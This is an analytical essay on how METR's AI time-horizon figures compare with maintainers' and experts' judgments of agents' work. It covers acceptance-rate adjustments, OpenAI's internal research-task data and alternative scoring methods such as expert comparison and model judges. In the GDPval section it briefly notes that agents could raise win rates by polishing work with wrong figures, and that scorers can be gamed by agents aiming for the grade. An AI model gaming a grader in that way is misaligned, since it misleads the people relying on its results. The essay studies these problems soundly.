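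METR put each change into a private copy of the project as it stood when the issue arose, and the maintainers reviewed it on GitHub as usual. They accepted it or requested changes, gave the main reason for any rejection, and estimated how close it was to being mergeable. METR didn't tell them whether a person or a model had written it. The projects' automatic checks no longer worked on the old versions, so METR told the maintainers that the code had passed tests. METR also asked them to ignore missing tests, which favored the agents.

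As a control, the maintainers reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so acceptance on 34% of issues became an adjusted score of 50%.

Before this adjustment, the models' pass rate on the tests averaged 34.9 percentage points above the rate at which maintainers accepted their work. After it, the gap was 24.2 points, with a standard error of 2.7. These gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of issues and that the maintainers accepted their work on about 23%, or 33% after adjustment. Before adjustment, the maintainers thus accepted about 39% of the changes that passed the tests, a little under 60% of the rate at which they accepted human changes. METR's summary is that roughly half of the passing changes would not be merged, even after allowing for noise.

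METR got a similar result with a lower standard, which counted a change as a success if the maintainer thought it at least 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human changes met this standard, and the models' adjusted scores were still roughly half their scores on the tests.

The maintainers rejected changes mainly because the code was poor, because it damaged other parts of the project, or because it failed to fix the issue at all. The Decoder emphasizes that many rejections were for functional errors, not style. The mix of reasons differed between models. Claude Opus 4's acceptance rate was barely higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but many changes that would earlier have failed the tests now passed them and fell short only on quality. GPT-5 wrote noticeably worse code than Anthropic's models.

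To calculate these rates, METR assumed that the maintainers would have rejected every change that failed the tests. The 31 failing changes covered 27 issues, and the tests had rejected a valid fix on only one of them (3.7%). OpenAI's audit of the benchmark found a much higher rate, but it looked at problems that models often failed. METR's sample was small and not random, and a true rate as high as 19% would be statistically compatible with it. Even if 19% of all failing changes were good, the maintainers' acceptance rate would rise only from 23% to about 31%, far below the 58% that passed the tests.

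### Why a modest rejection rate shortens the horizon so much

We need the horizon curve to convert a rejection rate into a length of time. Suppose maintainers accept a share *a* of passing work, whatever the length of the task. If the agent passes the tests with probability *p*, it produces acceptable work with probability *a* × *p*. For that to equal 50%, *p* must be 0.5 / *a*.

If maintainers accept 70% of passing work, the agent needs a 71.4% chance of passing the tests. The log-odds of 71.4% are ln(0.714 / 0.286) = 0.92. With a slope of 0.6 per doubling, the task has to be 0.92 / 0.6 = 1.53 doublings shorter than the original horizon, and 2 to the power of 1.53 is 2.9. The horizon therefore shrinks 2.9-fold. In general, with slope β, it shrinks by a factor of

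2^(ln(0.5 / (*a* − 0.5)) / β).

| Share of passing work that maintainers accept | Pass rate needed on the tests | Horizon shrinks by | A four-hour horizon becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 1 | 4 hours |
| 90% | 56% | 1.3 times | about 3 hours |
| 80% | 63% | 1.8 times | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 70% | 71% | 2.9 times | 83 minutes |
| 60% | 83% | 6.4 times | 37 minutes |
| 55% | 91% | 14 times | 17 minutes |
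| 50% | 100% | no limit | none |

The horizon shrinks this much because success falls slowly as tasks get longer. Halving a task's length raises the agent's chance of passing only from 50% to 65%, so requiring a slightly higher pass rate shortens the horizon a lot. If maintainers accept only 50% of passing work, the agent would have to pass the tests every time to have half its work accepted. The curve never reaches 100%, so no positive 50% horizon remains. The 80% horizon disappears sooner, once maintainers reject more than a fifth of passing work.

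The effect of 60% acceptance depends heavily on the slope. It shortens the horizon 2.5-fold if the slope is 1.2, but 87-fold if the slope is 0.25, which is about the slope that Greenblatt's forecast for self-checkable work implies.

It also depends on the assumption that acceptance doesn't vary with length. Maintainers probably reject a one-line fix less often than a 500-line change, because a longer change has more in it to object to. Suppose they accept 50% of passing work on four-hour tasks, 60% on two-hour tasks and 70% on one-hour tasks, gaining ten points with each halving. An agent with a four-hour horizon on the tests would then have a horizon of about 71 minutes on acceptable work, which is 3.4 times shorter. If they accepted 50% at every length, the agent would have no horizon on acceptable work at all.

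### Fifty minutes or eight

METR also calculated horizons from the March data, once from the test results and once from the maintainers' decisions.

| Model | Horizon by tests | Horizon by maintainers | Ratio of the rounded figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 min | 2 min | 2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 min | 6 min | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 min | 4 min | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 39 min | 2 min | 20 |
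| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 min | 8 min | 6 |

METR calls the result for Claude Sonnet 4.5 roughly a sevenfold overstatement, but the rounded figures give a ratio of 6.25, and the unrounded ones could give at most about 6.7. METR considers the existence of a large gap the most robust finding of this analysis. The size of the gap is much less certain, ranging from twofold to about twentyfold across the five models. For GPT-5, rounding alone would allow a ratio anywhere from 15 to 26, because its horizon as judged by maintainers is only two minutes. METR's chart gives the average difference between the two horizons as 27.5 hours, but the figures for the individual models show that the unit must be minutes.

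The estimates are unstable partly because of the benchmark's time data. Annotators put each issue into a time range, such as 15 minutes to an hour, and nobody timed people working on the issues. METR used the geometric mean of each range, which is 30 minutes in this example. Most issues fall within a narrow band of lengths, so METR had to extend the curve well beyond the data to find where it crosses 50%.

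If maintainers accepted 39% of passing changes at every task length, none of the five models would have a 50% horizon. METR still gets positive horizons because it fits a logistic curve, which always approaches 100% success as tasks get shorter. Its horizons of two to eight minutes therefore depend on how maintainers would judge work on very short tasks, on which the study has little data. If we treat some of the maintainers' strictness as noise and use the adjusted acceptance rate of about 58%, the formula does give a horizon, reduced by a factor of about eight, which is in the middle of METR's range.

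These figures are not substitutes for the horizons from METR's own suite. GPT-5's horizon was 214 minutes on TH1.1 and 39 minutes on this benchmark, even when scored by the tests. The benchmark's annotators estimated times for an engineer who knew the code a little, while METR times newcomers, and the tasks also differ. Only the ratio could apply to METR's suite, and it may not. If an agent finds a collision in the modified MD5, for example, the result has no documentation or style for a maintainer to object to, so passing the test is enough. Nobody has published a quality review of honest HCAST runs, but the share of false passes there is probably lower than on code that people have to maintain.

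### How far reviewers agree

A human standard is useful only if different people apply it in roughly the same way. In the experiment with METR's own issues, Kwa and colleagues had several people score the same code. The maintainers' scores correlated at 88 to 91%, and the contractors' at only 50 to 60%. The maintainers were also faster, taking 3.5 minutes per run while the contractors took 8. Both times are far less than an hour of expert review per run, although these changes were small. Reviewers who know the project therefore seem to be faster and more consistent, but any one project has few of them.

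Only one maintainer reviewed each change in the March study, so the study did not directly measure how often maintainers agree. The control offers indirect evidence, since maintainers rejected 32% of the human-written changes that their own projects had merged. Some of these rejections may be due to changed standards, the missing automatic checks, or chance. On average, the maintainers rated the human-written changes about 90% of the way to being mergeable, so most disagreements seem to have been about final details.

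After adjustment, the gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest each had a single reviewer, so we can't tell whether pytest's issues were harder to solve acceptably or its maintainer was stricter. The overall figure of 24 points depends on the judgments of four reviewers, and a different four could have moved it by more than its standard error suggests, because METR calculated that error by resampling changes, not reviewers.

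Dividing by 68% corrects for good work that maintainers reject but not for bad work they accept. If maintainers accept 68% of good changes and no bad ones, an acceptance rate of 39% means about 58% of the passing changes were good. If they also accept 10% of bad changes, the share of good ones falls to 50%, because (0.39 − 0.10) / (0.68 − 0.10) = 0.5.

Maintainers sometimes accept bad changes. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined coding agents' fixes meant to make software faster. Of 30 fixes that maintainers had merged, 18 delivered the improvement and nine produced no significant gain or made things slower. Twenty-eight of the fixes came with tests, but for 17 of those, the tests also passed on the old, slow code, so they couldn't have shown whether the fix worked. A program that measures speed would have judged these fixes more accurately than the maintainers did.

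Reviewers may also be biased against AI-written code. METR concealed who wrote each change, but it admits that maintainers might have guessed from the style or recognized a human change that their project had merged. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) asked developers how willing they would be to accept changes that had passed automatic checks, without further explanation. When the change reorganized code without altering its behavior, 146 respondents rated the AI-written version lower than the human one, and 21 rated it higher. For added tests, the numbers were 81 and 39. The penalty didn't depend reliably on how much code review experience respondents had. A survey of intentions can't show how many of METR's rejections came from such a bias, but any bias against AI-written code would make the measured gap too large.

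Agents' merge rates look much higher in real projects. *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) found that developers had merged 73.5% of the AI-written changes it studied, all of which reorganized existing Python code. That isn't a fair comparison with 39%, because somebody chose to submit each change and may have improved it first. Many of the merged changes introduced new style warnings, and some introduced possible security problems without any visible discussion. Working developers may be less strict than the maintainers METR pays to review carefully.

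### One attempt and no feedback

METR does not claim to have found a limit on what agents can do, partly because of the conditions the agents worked under. Developers usually get comments on a change they submit, then revise and resubmit it. The agents had one attempt, while the human-written changes in the control were the final versions that the projects had merged.

In a fairer comparison, the same maintainers would review people's first attempts. The closest example is the contractors' work on METR's own issues, where maintainers could have merged three of the four solutions they reviewed. With so few cases, we can conclude only that skilled newcomers' first attempts are not always acceptable either.

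Feedback could change the horizon a lot, because the horizon is very sensitive to the acceptance rate. Suppose maintainers accept 58% of an agent's passing work at first, and the agent can repair half of the rejected changes after one round of comments. Acceptance then rises to 79%, and the factor by which the horizon is reduced falls from about eight to about 1.9. Nobody has measured how many rejected changes agents can repair after feedback. The resulting horizon would also describe an agent working with a reviewer, which takes somebody's time, rather than an agent working alone.

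METR also thinks better instructions could solve many of the problems with code quality and project standards. This is plausible for documentation, which agents may omit because nobody asks for it. But in the August study METR had told the agent to run the project's formatting checks, and three of its four passing changes still had formatting or typing errors. Style instructions also do little for changes that fail to fix the issue. The strongest evidence that the gap can close is that, according to METR, Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality, so better training can reduce at least some of the problem.

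This reply weakens the claim that agents can't write acceptable code, but it doesn't affect the critics' main point about benchmarks. A 58% pass rate still isn't the share of real issues an agent can resolve on its own, whatever the reason for the rejections.

### What newer models have done

The newest model in any of the three studies is Claude Sonnet 4.5, from autumn 2025. Measured horizons have grown several-fold since then. Nobody appears to have repeated the maintainer study with models from 2026, so the 24-point gap applies to models that developers have already replaced.

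A commenter on *Are LLMs not getting better?*, an essay about the March study, wrote that in their own experience 20 to 30% of changes were mergeable on the first try. That is close to the 23% that the study implies, but it is one person's impression.

The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test that includes 2026 models. METR had six models work on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, with up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements of about 1% and 1.5%. METR found that the apparent gains of two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, were random noise. The contest's maintainer thought that about 70% of the models' ideas could in principle be added to the project, though many weren't very original.

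This 70% isn't comparable with the acceptance rates in the March study. The maintainer judged ideas rather than finished code, and "in principle" is a lower standard than a decision to merge. Also, the clock in a speedrun already measures most of what the maintainer cares about, so a reviewer has less to object to than in an ordinary project.

The November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues points the other way. METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful on the update's evaluation-design task, Newsroom America reports. The task had no tests, so the result doesn't measure how often reviewers would reject work that passes a scorer. It does show that 2026 models can still fail completely in the judgment of the people who would use their work.

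## Whether agents improve as fast on work that needs judgment

Maintainers' rejections can show that a horizon is too long, but a single study can't show whether the error is growing. Delaying a forecast by a fixed time corrects for a constant error, but not if agents fall further behind on judgment-heavy work every year. METR has looked for signs of a widening gap since its original paper.

### Messier tasks in the original suite

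Kwa and colleagues rated the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on the 16 messiness factors, which include whether resources are limited, whether the problem is new and whether the environment changes during the work. Among tasks of equal length, models did worse on the messier ones. But successive models improved at similar rates on the messier and less messy halves of the tasks, with no sign of leveling off on the messier half.

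One would expect this if messiness made tasks harder in the same way extra length does, so that a messy two-hour task was as hard for every model as a tidy six-hour one.

The comparison between the messier and less messy halves of the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks is probably too coarse to detect a modest difference in pace. The doubling time for the full suite of 170 tasks had a margin of error of about 19% in either direction, and each half has only about 52 tasks. If the margin shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, each half's margin would be about 1.8 times as wide, or 34%. The time horizon on the messier half could have taken a quarter longer to double, and the two halves would still have looked much alike.

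A larger sample of the same tasks wouldn't settle the question either, because even the messiest task had an automatic scorer. The result is a reason to expect agents to improve as fast on work that needs judgment, but the analysis was done too early to show whether training on checkable rewards has widened the gap since early 2025.

### Other fields with the same kind of scoring

In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* applied the method to nine existing benchmarks. Horizons for science questions, mathematics contests and software ranged from 50 to 200 minutes or more, and doubled every two to six months. Horizons for using a computer through its graphical interface were far shorter and about two years behind, but grew at a similar rate.

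The computer-use result supports the view that the gap is a constant factor, because it shows that agents can be much better at one kind of work than another and still improve at a similar rate on both. But programs score these benchmarks too. METR notes that benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score, which makes them easy to improve on through reinforcement learning, and it expects every benchmark to be easier than real work in the same field. It says it doesn't know how large this difference is, or whether it is a constant factor or a difference in the rate of growth.

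METR also suspects that people tend to build benchmarks in fields where AI is about to improve, which would make growth look faster than it is across all work. It points out that the benchmarks hardly cover the main skills of management or nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the US.

Self-driving was the only field for which METR didn't use a benchmark. METR measured how long Tesla's driving software runs between failures and found a doubling time of about 20 months. The difficulty of scoring probably doesn't explain this slow pace, because people can usually recognize a driving failure without expert judgment. Driving software also differs from language models in many other ways, so the result doesn't establish that progress slows whenever performance is measured in the real world. It does show that horizons can grow several times more slowly in one field than in another,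 so judgment-heavy work may not improve at the same rate as software.

### The trend in what maintainers accept

METR's March 2026 study compared automated test scores with the rate at which maintainers accepted agents' code changes, for five models released between mid-2024 and autumn 2025. In most versions of the analysis, test scores rose faster than the acceptance rate, measured in percentage points per year.

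| Version of the analysis | How much faster test scores rose (points per year) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| All five models, adjusted for the maintainers' strictness | 9.6 | 5.5 |
| The same, without GPT-5 | 4.1 | 12.1 |
| All five models, unadjusted | 15.5 | 4.6 |
| Unadjusted, counting changes at least 80% of the way to mergeable | 12.3 | 4.0 |
| scikit-learn only, adjusted | −12.1 | 10.0 |
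| Sphinx only, adjusted | 21.4 | 7.6 |

The main estimate of 9.6 points has a 95% interval from about −1 to 20, so it is compatible with no difference. In one version, METR left out GPT-5 because it wasn't the best model on the benchmark when it came out, and this more than halved the estimate. In scikit-learn, the maintainers' acceptance rate rose faster than the test scores, though that estimate is noisy too. METR calls the overall result weak evidence that acceptable work improves more slowly. Its standard errors also don't account for uncertainty from the choice of models or the small sample of human changes behind the adjustment.

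Percentage points are also misleading for this question, because a constant factor between two horizons doesn't produce a constant gap in points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's changes passed the tests and went to review on 30 of 95 issues, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's did on 63, so the pass rate rose from about 32% to 66% in 15 months. If the horizon on acceptable work had always been a third of the horizon on the tests, with a slope of 0.6 per doubling, the acceptance rate for tasks of one length would have risen from about 15% to 43%. The gap would have grown from 17 points to 23, or about five points a year, although the factor never changed. That yearly growth is about half of METR's main estimate, and the rest of the estimate is smaller than the standard error.

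The horizons that METR calculated from the same data avoid this problem but have another. Between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the horizon based on tests rose from 4 to 50 minutes, doubling about every four months. The horizon based on maintainers' judgments rose from 2 to 8 minutes, doubling every seven or eight months. If both trends were real, the horizon for acceptable work would be growing about half as fast. But nearly all of the divergence comes from the step between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. After that, the ratio between the two horizons rose only from about five to about six. The first step depends on the two-minute horizon for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which did badly on everything, and the benchmark has little data on two-minute tasks.

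### METR's update of November 2026

Kinniment and colleagues report in the title of their November update that capabilities relevant to AI research "are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure". The improvement is clearest on the time horizon, for which Faisal cites a doubling time of 3.6 months, or about tenfold growth a year.

Earlier coverage of METR's chart usually gave a doubling time of about four months. The difference from 3.6 months is too small to mean much, because the update also changed the tasks. When METR last changed its suite, in January, it described the trend as "somewhat sensitive to task composition" (METR, 2026). Readers also can't be sure that the new horizon covers only scorable work.

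The update's two judgment tasks relate to AI research. For the evaluation-design task, Newsroom America quotes METR as judging newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" and models from a year ago "clearly below the bar". The same article reports that METR's employees considered none of the designs useful, and Faisal writes that no model cleared the bar. METR's own wording is more favorable to the models than either statement and should take precedence because METR did the grading. A design might also clear a minimum standard without being one the researchers would use, which would explain some of the disagreement.

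Models did worse than people on the other task, scoring philosophical arguments. To learn whether models are catching up, METR would need results from several generations of models on the same arguments.

The evaluation-design verdicts improved a lot in a year, from clear failure to a marginal pass, but they are too imprecise to show whether this was as fast as the growth on scorable tasks. There, the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, or about 3.3 times a year. Suppose "borderline above" means that reviewers would accept half of a model's designs. If "clearly below" means they would have accepted 5%, the log-odds of success rose by 2.9. At a slope of 0.6 per doubling, that equals 4.9 doublings, which is faster than the scorable trend. If it means 20%, the rise equals 2.3 doublings, which is slower.

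The press accounts of the verdicts also include no human comparison. If METR paid a competent newcomer to design an evaluation, its researchers might well place that design near the bar too. Nobody can assign the task a length until somebody has timed people whose designs the researchers accept.

Newsroom America reports that Matt Putz, who contributed to METR's update, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. The experts it cites agree that definitive answers about automated AI research are still far off.

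### OpenAI's figures for its own research tasks

AI companies can observe agents on work that wasn't chosen to fit a benchmark, because their researchers give agents whatever they need done. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes using an AI system, which the company calls an agentic classifier, to decide whether an agent succeeded on such work. OpenAI groups the tasks by an estimate of how long each would take a person.

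OpenAI found that success rates generally rose from January to July at several levels of difficulty. But over the previous six months, a person had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

The November sequel under the same main title, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), reports that the rate of success without human help rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

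These four figures allow a rough estimate of OpenAI's internal horizon using METR's curve. The geometric means of the two ranges' endpoints are about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, exactly one doubling apart. In March, the log-odds of success were −1.21 for the shorter range and −1.90 for the longer, so the slope was 0.69 per doubling. In October, they were −0.16 and −0.62, so the slope was 0.46. Extending each curve to 50% and 80% success gives the horizons below.

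| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | about 51 minutes | about 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes | 19 months |

Whether agents improve as fast on real work depends heavily on the success rate at which the horizon is measured. At 50%, the internal horizon grew somewhat more slowly than METR's, which doubled every 3.6 months, but the difference could easily be error. If the slope had stayed at 0.6 in both months, the two ranges would imply doubling times of 4.0 and 3.3 months. At 80%, the horizon barely moved because agents improved more on the longer tasks than on the shorter ones. This flattened the curve of success rate against task length and put the 80% point much further below the 50% point.

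The 80% result is fragile because it comes from extending the curve to tasks far shorter than those in either range. If the October figure for the longer range had been 30% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would have been about 36 minutes and its doubling time under five months. With only two points to fit, a worse result on long tasks makes the curve steeper, which lengthens the 80% horizon and makes progress at that level look faster.

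The same calculation gives a rough idea of how the gap to METR's figures changed. METR put Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, at about 14.5 hours, which is about 17 times OpenAI's internal 50% horizon in March. The working week that Faisal reports in November is about 18 times the October figure. The two ratios are close, but partly by luck. METR's 14.5-hour estimate had a 95% confidence interval of 6 to 98 hours, and METR later lowered it to about 12 hours, which would reduce the March ratio to about 14. OpenAI's staff also presumably used OpenAI's models rather than Claude.

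### Naam's reading of the company data

Naam draws the opposite conclusion. In his essay on company data, he estimates that agents reach 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. He raised the OpenAI figure above the company's own to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and faults in the agents' tools. He argues that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than in forecasts based on METR's chart.

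The Google figure can't show growth, because the chart Google DeepMind published with the release of Gemini 4 Argon covers a single period. Naam's claim about the trend therefore depends on OpenAI's data alone, at the success rate where the horizon is most sensitive to the fit. He had OpenAI's monthly series, which is better evidence than the two ranges above. His conclusion about 80% success may well be right, but the figures for 50% don't show the same trend.

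He also compares the internal figures with forecasts instead of measurements. He converts scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into horizons with his rule of thumb, and finds 80% horizons 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's, which implies horizons of roughly six to nine hours. The longest 80% horizon he shows from METR itself is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026, which is 15 times the OpenAI figure. If forecasts grow faster than METR's measurements, the gap between forecasts and real work can widen while the gap between METR's suite and real work stays the same.

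Naam accepts that some of the gap comes from METR timing newcomers, not from messy work. He notes that an expert in the field might finish the same task up to ten times faster. Dividing his ratios by ten leaves a factor of three or four for everything else, including vague goals and work that no program can score. This adjustment shrinks the gap but can't explain a change in it, unless the difference between newcomers and experts is also changing.

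### Why the company data can't settle it

OpenAI's figures cover real work, but they don't isolate the work that METR's rule keeps out. The September analysis excluded tasks whose true outcome the classifier couldn't determine. Those are presumably the tasks whose quality is hardest to judge, so the company data also filters out some judgment-heavy work, though less strictly than METR's rule does.

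Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate. In OpenAI's figures, agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25% of those that involved writing code for inference (running finished models). If monitoring made up a fifth of the tasks and inference code the rest, the overall success rate would be about 36%. If monitoring rose to two fifths, the rate would be about 47%, even if agents got no better at either kind of task.

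The bias could just as well be in the opposite direction. In September, OpenAI noted that researchers were delegating longer and more high-level tasks over time. If researchers give agents harder work as soon as the agents can handle easier work, the success rate will understate the improvement. METR avoids both problems by giving every model the same tasks.

In the breakdown by kind of work, agents succeeded more often on writing and analysis, which usually need a reader's judgment, than on code, which a program can often test. TechRadar gives success rates from August to October of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. The tasks may differ in length, since a status update takes less time than a piece of infrastructure. The classifier may also miss more failures when there's no test to run, because a mistake in a confident summary can be harder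 to spot than a broken program. If so, the company data would overstate agents' success most on the work that is hardest to check.

According to TechRadar, the researchers say that agents still struggle with research judgment and experiment planning, and that seemingly finished work can need substantial correction. OpenAI's staff also make little use of agents for the work that needs the most judgment. In the September data, high-level planning made up a minimal share of the text agents produced, so success rates on delegated tasks provide almost no evidence of how well agents do it.

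There are a few signs that the way researchers come up with ideas is changing. According to Infobae, the people who worked on pretraining for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, attributed all of its central ideas to people. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, pretraining researchers described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was their own but only began to work well after Codex suggested a change. For both models, researchers in post-training and safety monitoring attributed every idea they named to people. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their lead in ideas for long.

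These recollections are the only evidence here about how well agents choose what to try, which is the kind of work METR's scorers are least able to measure. They cover two models released less than three months apart, and people may misjudge where an idea came from in a long conversation. They support the view that agents' research judgment is improving, but they don't show whether it is improving as fast as the time horizon.

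Another approach is to look for signs that better agents have sped up AI research as a whole. Naam relays METR's estimate that Anthropic's internal index of model capability rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, and METR's view that AI-assisted research had probably caused most of the acceleration by October 2026. If that is right, agents are useful for much more than passing tests. But the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the same acceleration. Even if agents did speed up research, people could have supplied the judgment while agents wrote the code.

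### A measurement that would decide it

Nobody knows whether the gap between scorable and judgment-heavy work is constant or widening. The evidence for widening comes mainly from OpenAI's 80% horizon and the March study's test scores, both of which are very sensitive to small changes in the data. The evidence for a constant factor comes mainly from tasks that a program could score. A gap that widens slowly, perhaps by a factor of two over a year, would fit all the evidence above.

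A decisive study would need two sets of tasks with the same range of human completion times, measured on the same group of people. A program would score one set, and reviewers who don't know which model did the work would judge the other. The researchers would run several generations of models on both sets, then divide each model's time horizon on the scorable work by its horizon on the judged work. If that ratio stays flat across generations, the gap is a constant factor, and if it rises, agents are improving more slowly on work that needs judgment.

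The models' release dates would have to be far enough apart for a difference in growth rates to show. Suppose the horizon on scorable work doubles every 3.6 months and the horizon on judged work doubles every 7.2 months. After six months, the ratio between the two horizons would have grown only 1.8-fold, which the uncertainty in a single model's horizon could hide. After 18 months, it would have grown 5.7-fold, which would be hard to miss. The reviewers should also judge the old and new models' work together, so that a change in their standards isn't mistaken for a change in the models.

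Scoring the same attempts both ways, as METR did in March, would make the ratio more precise, because an unusually hard task lowers both horizons. But this works only on tasks that already have a scorer. It can show whether agents are getting better at meeting reviewers' extra demands, but not whether they are improving at work such as designing an evaluation. To measure that, METR would still have to find people whose designs its researchers accept and time them.

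## How to score work that no program can score

A study of that kind depends on judging work without an automatic scorer. METR's researchers graded evaluation designs themselves for the November update by Kinniment and colleagues, but estimating a time horizon takes hundreds of runs on tasks of many lengths. Any replacement for the scorer therefore has to be cheap, give similar results whoever applies it, and be hard to game for agents that aim for the grade instead of doing the work. It also has to give a pass or a fail, or a result METR could convert into one.

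### Blind comparison by experts

For OpenAI's *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had professionals judge AI models on ordinary office work. The full benchmark has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. People with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks from their own work, and the average task takes an expert about seven hours.

An expert in the same occupation scores a task by ranking two or more unlabeled pieces of work, one of them by a human professional. The expert also receives the request and any reference files. Claude Opus 4.1, the best of the seven models tested, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons with human work.

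An expert's first comparison on a task took 109 minutes on average, which costs $86 at median wages. OpenAI collected nine comparisons for each model on each of 220 tasks, or 1,980 per model. These would take about 3,600 hours at 109 minutes each, though experts presumably worked faster when they saw a task again. One comparison per task would take about 400 hours and cost about $19,000, a little over a quarter of what it would cost METR to review every run on TH1.1.

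Two experts who judged the same comparison agreed 71% of the time. Suppose one piece of work is always truly better, and each expert independently picks it with probability *q*. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so *q*² + (1 − *q*)² = 0.71, which makes *q* about 82%. The majority of three experts would be right about 92% of the time, so using three graders, as OpenAI did, would remove more than half of the errors a single expert would make.

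OpenAI hid the models' names, but experts could sometimes guess the author from the style. OpenAI's models used many dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name. Presentation also affects the ranking. When the researchers told GPT-5 to check its files carefully, mainly for formatting faults, its win rate rose by five points. Clients care about formatting too, so this may be a real improvement, but an agent could also raise its win rate by polishing work whose figures are wrong.

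Win rates were highest on tasks of under two hours and fell steadily as tasks got longer, so one could fit METR's curve to them. But the 50% point would instead be the task length at which experts prefer the model's work as often as a professional's. An agent as good as the professionals would score 50% at every length and have no single horizon, and a better one would never fall to 50%.

Beating a professional is also harder than doing acceptable work. GPT-5 won 39% of its comparisons. When other experts reviewed work that had lost, they rated about 29% of it bad or catastrophic, and most often called it acceptable but weaker than the human version. At most about 18% of GPT-5's work was therefore unusable (0.29 × 0.61), and roughly four fifths might have passed if the standard were acceptable work. The choice between these two standards would change the time horizon far more than the experts'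 disagreements would.

GDPval uses experts instead of a program to score the work, but its tasks aren't much messier than automatically scored ones. The instructions contain the full context, the model gets one attempt, and OpenAI left out tasks that require talking to other people. When the researchers cut the instructions to 42% of their length, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context.

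### Judging whether a client would accept the work

Reviewers for the Remote Labor Index make a decision closer to METR's pass or fail. This benchmark, released in 2025 by the non-profit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, consists of projects that freelancers had already completed. Reviewers compare the agent's result with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The benchmark also records how long the freelancers took, so its results could be used directly in METR's formula.

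This works well only once agents succeed on a fair share of the projects. Suppose reviewers accept an agent's work on one project in 40, and a typical project takes 12 hours. With a slope of 0.6 per doubling, the 50% horizon would be about six doublings below 12 hours, or roughly ten minutes. That figure would come entirely from extending the curve to lengths where the benchmark has no projects.

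Low success rates also make reviewers look more consistent than they are. Two reviewers who each accepted one project in 40 at random would agree about 95% of the time, because both would reject nearly everything. Reviewers' agreement is therefore weak evidence of consistency until they start to accept a substantial share of the work.

Disagreement between reviewers distorts the 50% horizon less than the 80% horizon, provided that reviewers are as likely to pass bad work as to fail good work. Suppose a single reviewer is wrong 18% of the time in both directions, like the experts in the calculation for GDPval. Where the agent truly succeeds half the time, the errors cancel, and the measured pass rate is also 50%. But for reviewers to pass 80% of its work, the agent would need a true success rate of about 96%, so its measured 80% horizon would be almost nine times too short. An evaluator who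 relies on single reviewers should therefore report only the 50% horizon.

### Model judges

A language model can judge work for much less money. Evaluators often give it a rubric, a written list of criteria that splits one large judgment into many small ones. PaperBench, for example, uses rubrics to grade attempts to replicate research. A criterion in words, such as "the report explains its assumptions", can cover many good answers that a test would reject. But the author of a rubric, like the author of a scorer, has to decide in advance what counts as good work.

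OpenAI trained a model to judge GDPval comparisons as its experts would. The model agreed with an expert 66% of the time, five points less than the experts agreed with one another. The gap in accuracy is larger. If each expert is right 82% of the time, a judge that agrees with them 66% of the time is right about 75% of the time, so it makes about two fifths more errors than an expert does. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend human experts and don't consider the model a full substitute.

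Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHorizon*, tested eleven models as judges of long computer tasks. Annotators wrote pairs of closely related instructions and recorded themselves carrying out each one on Windows, macOS or Linux. A recording counts as a success with its own instruction and as a failure with the other, so a judge can't rely on whether the work looks finished. In one failure, the instruction asks for a logo with a triangle, but the recording shows someone drawing a pentagon, recoloring it and exporting the file without trouble.

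The median recording has 121 steps, and the judge has to find the step that matters. The table shows how three of the judges did on the 528 hardest cases, which the researchers chose because three other models often misjudged them. The last column applies each judge's error rates to METR's curve, assuming a slope of 0.6 per doubling and the same error rates at every task length.

| Judge | Good runs it accepts | Bad runs it rejects | What a true four-hour horizon would look like |
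|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, using tools to search the recording | 71.8% | 90.0% | about 2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.7, using tools | 76.7% | 75.4% | about 4 hours 15 minutes |
| Qwen 3.6 27B, given the whole recording at once | 93.8% | 61.5% | about 19 hours |

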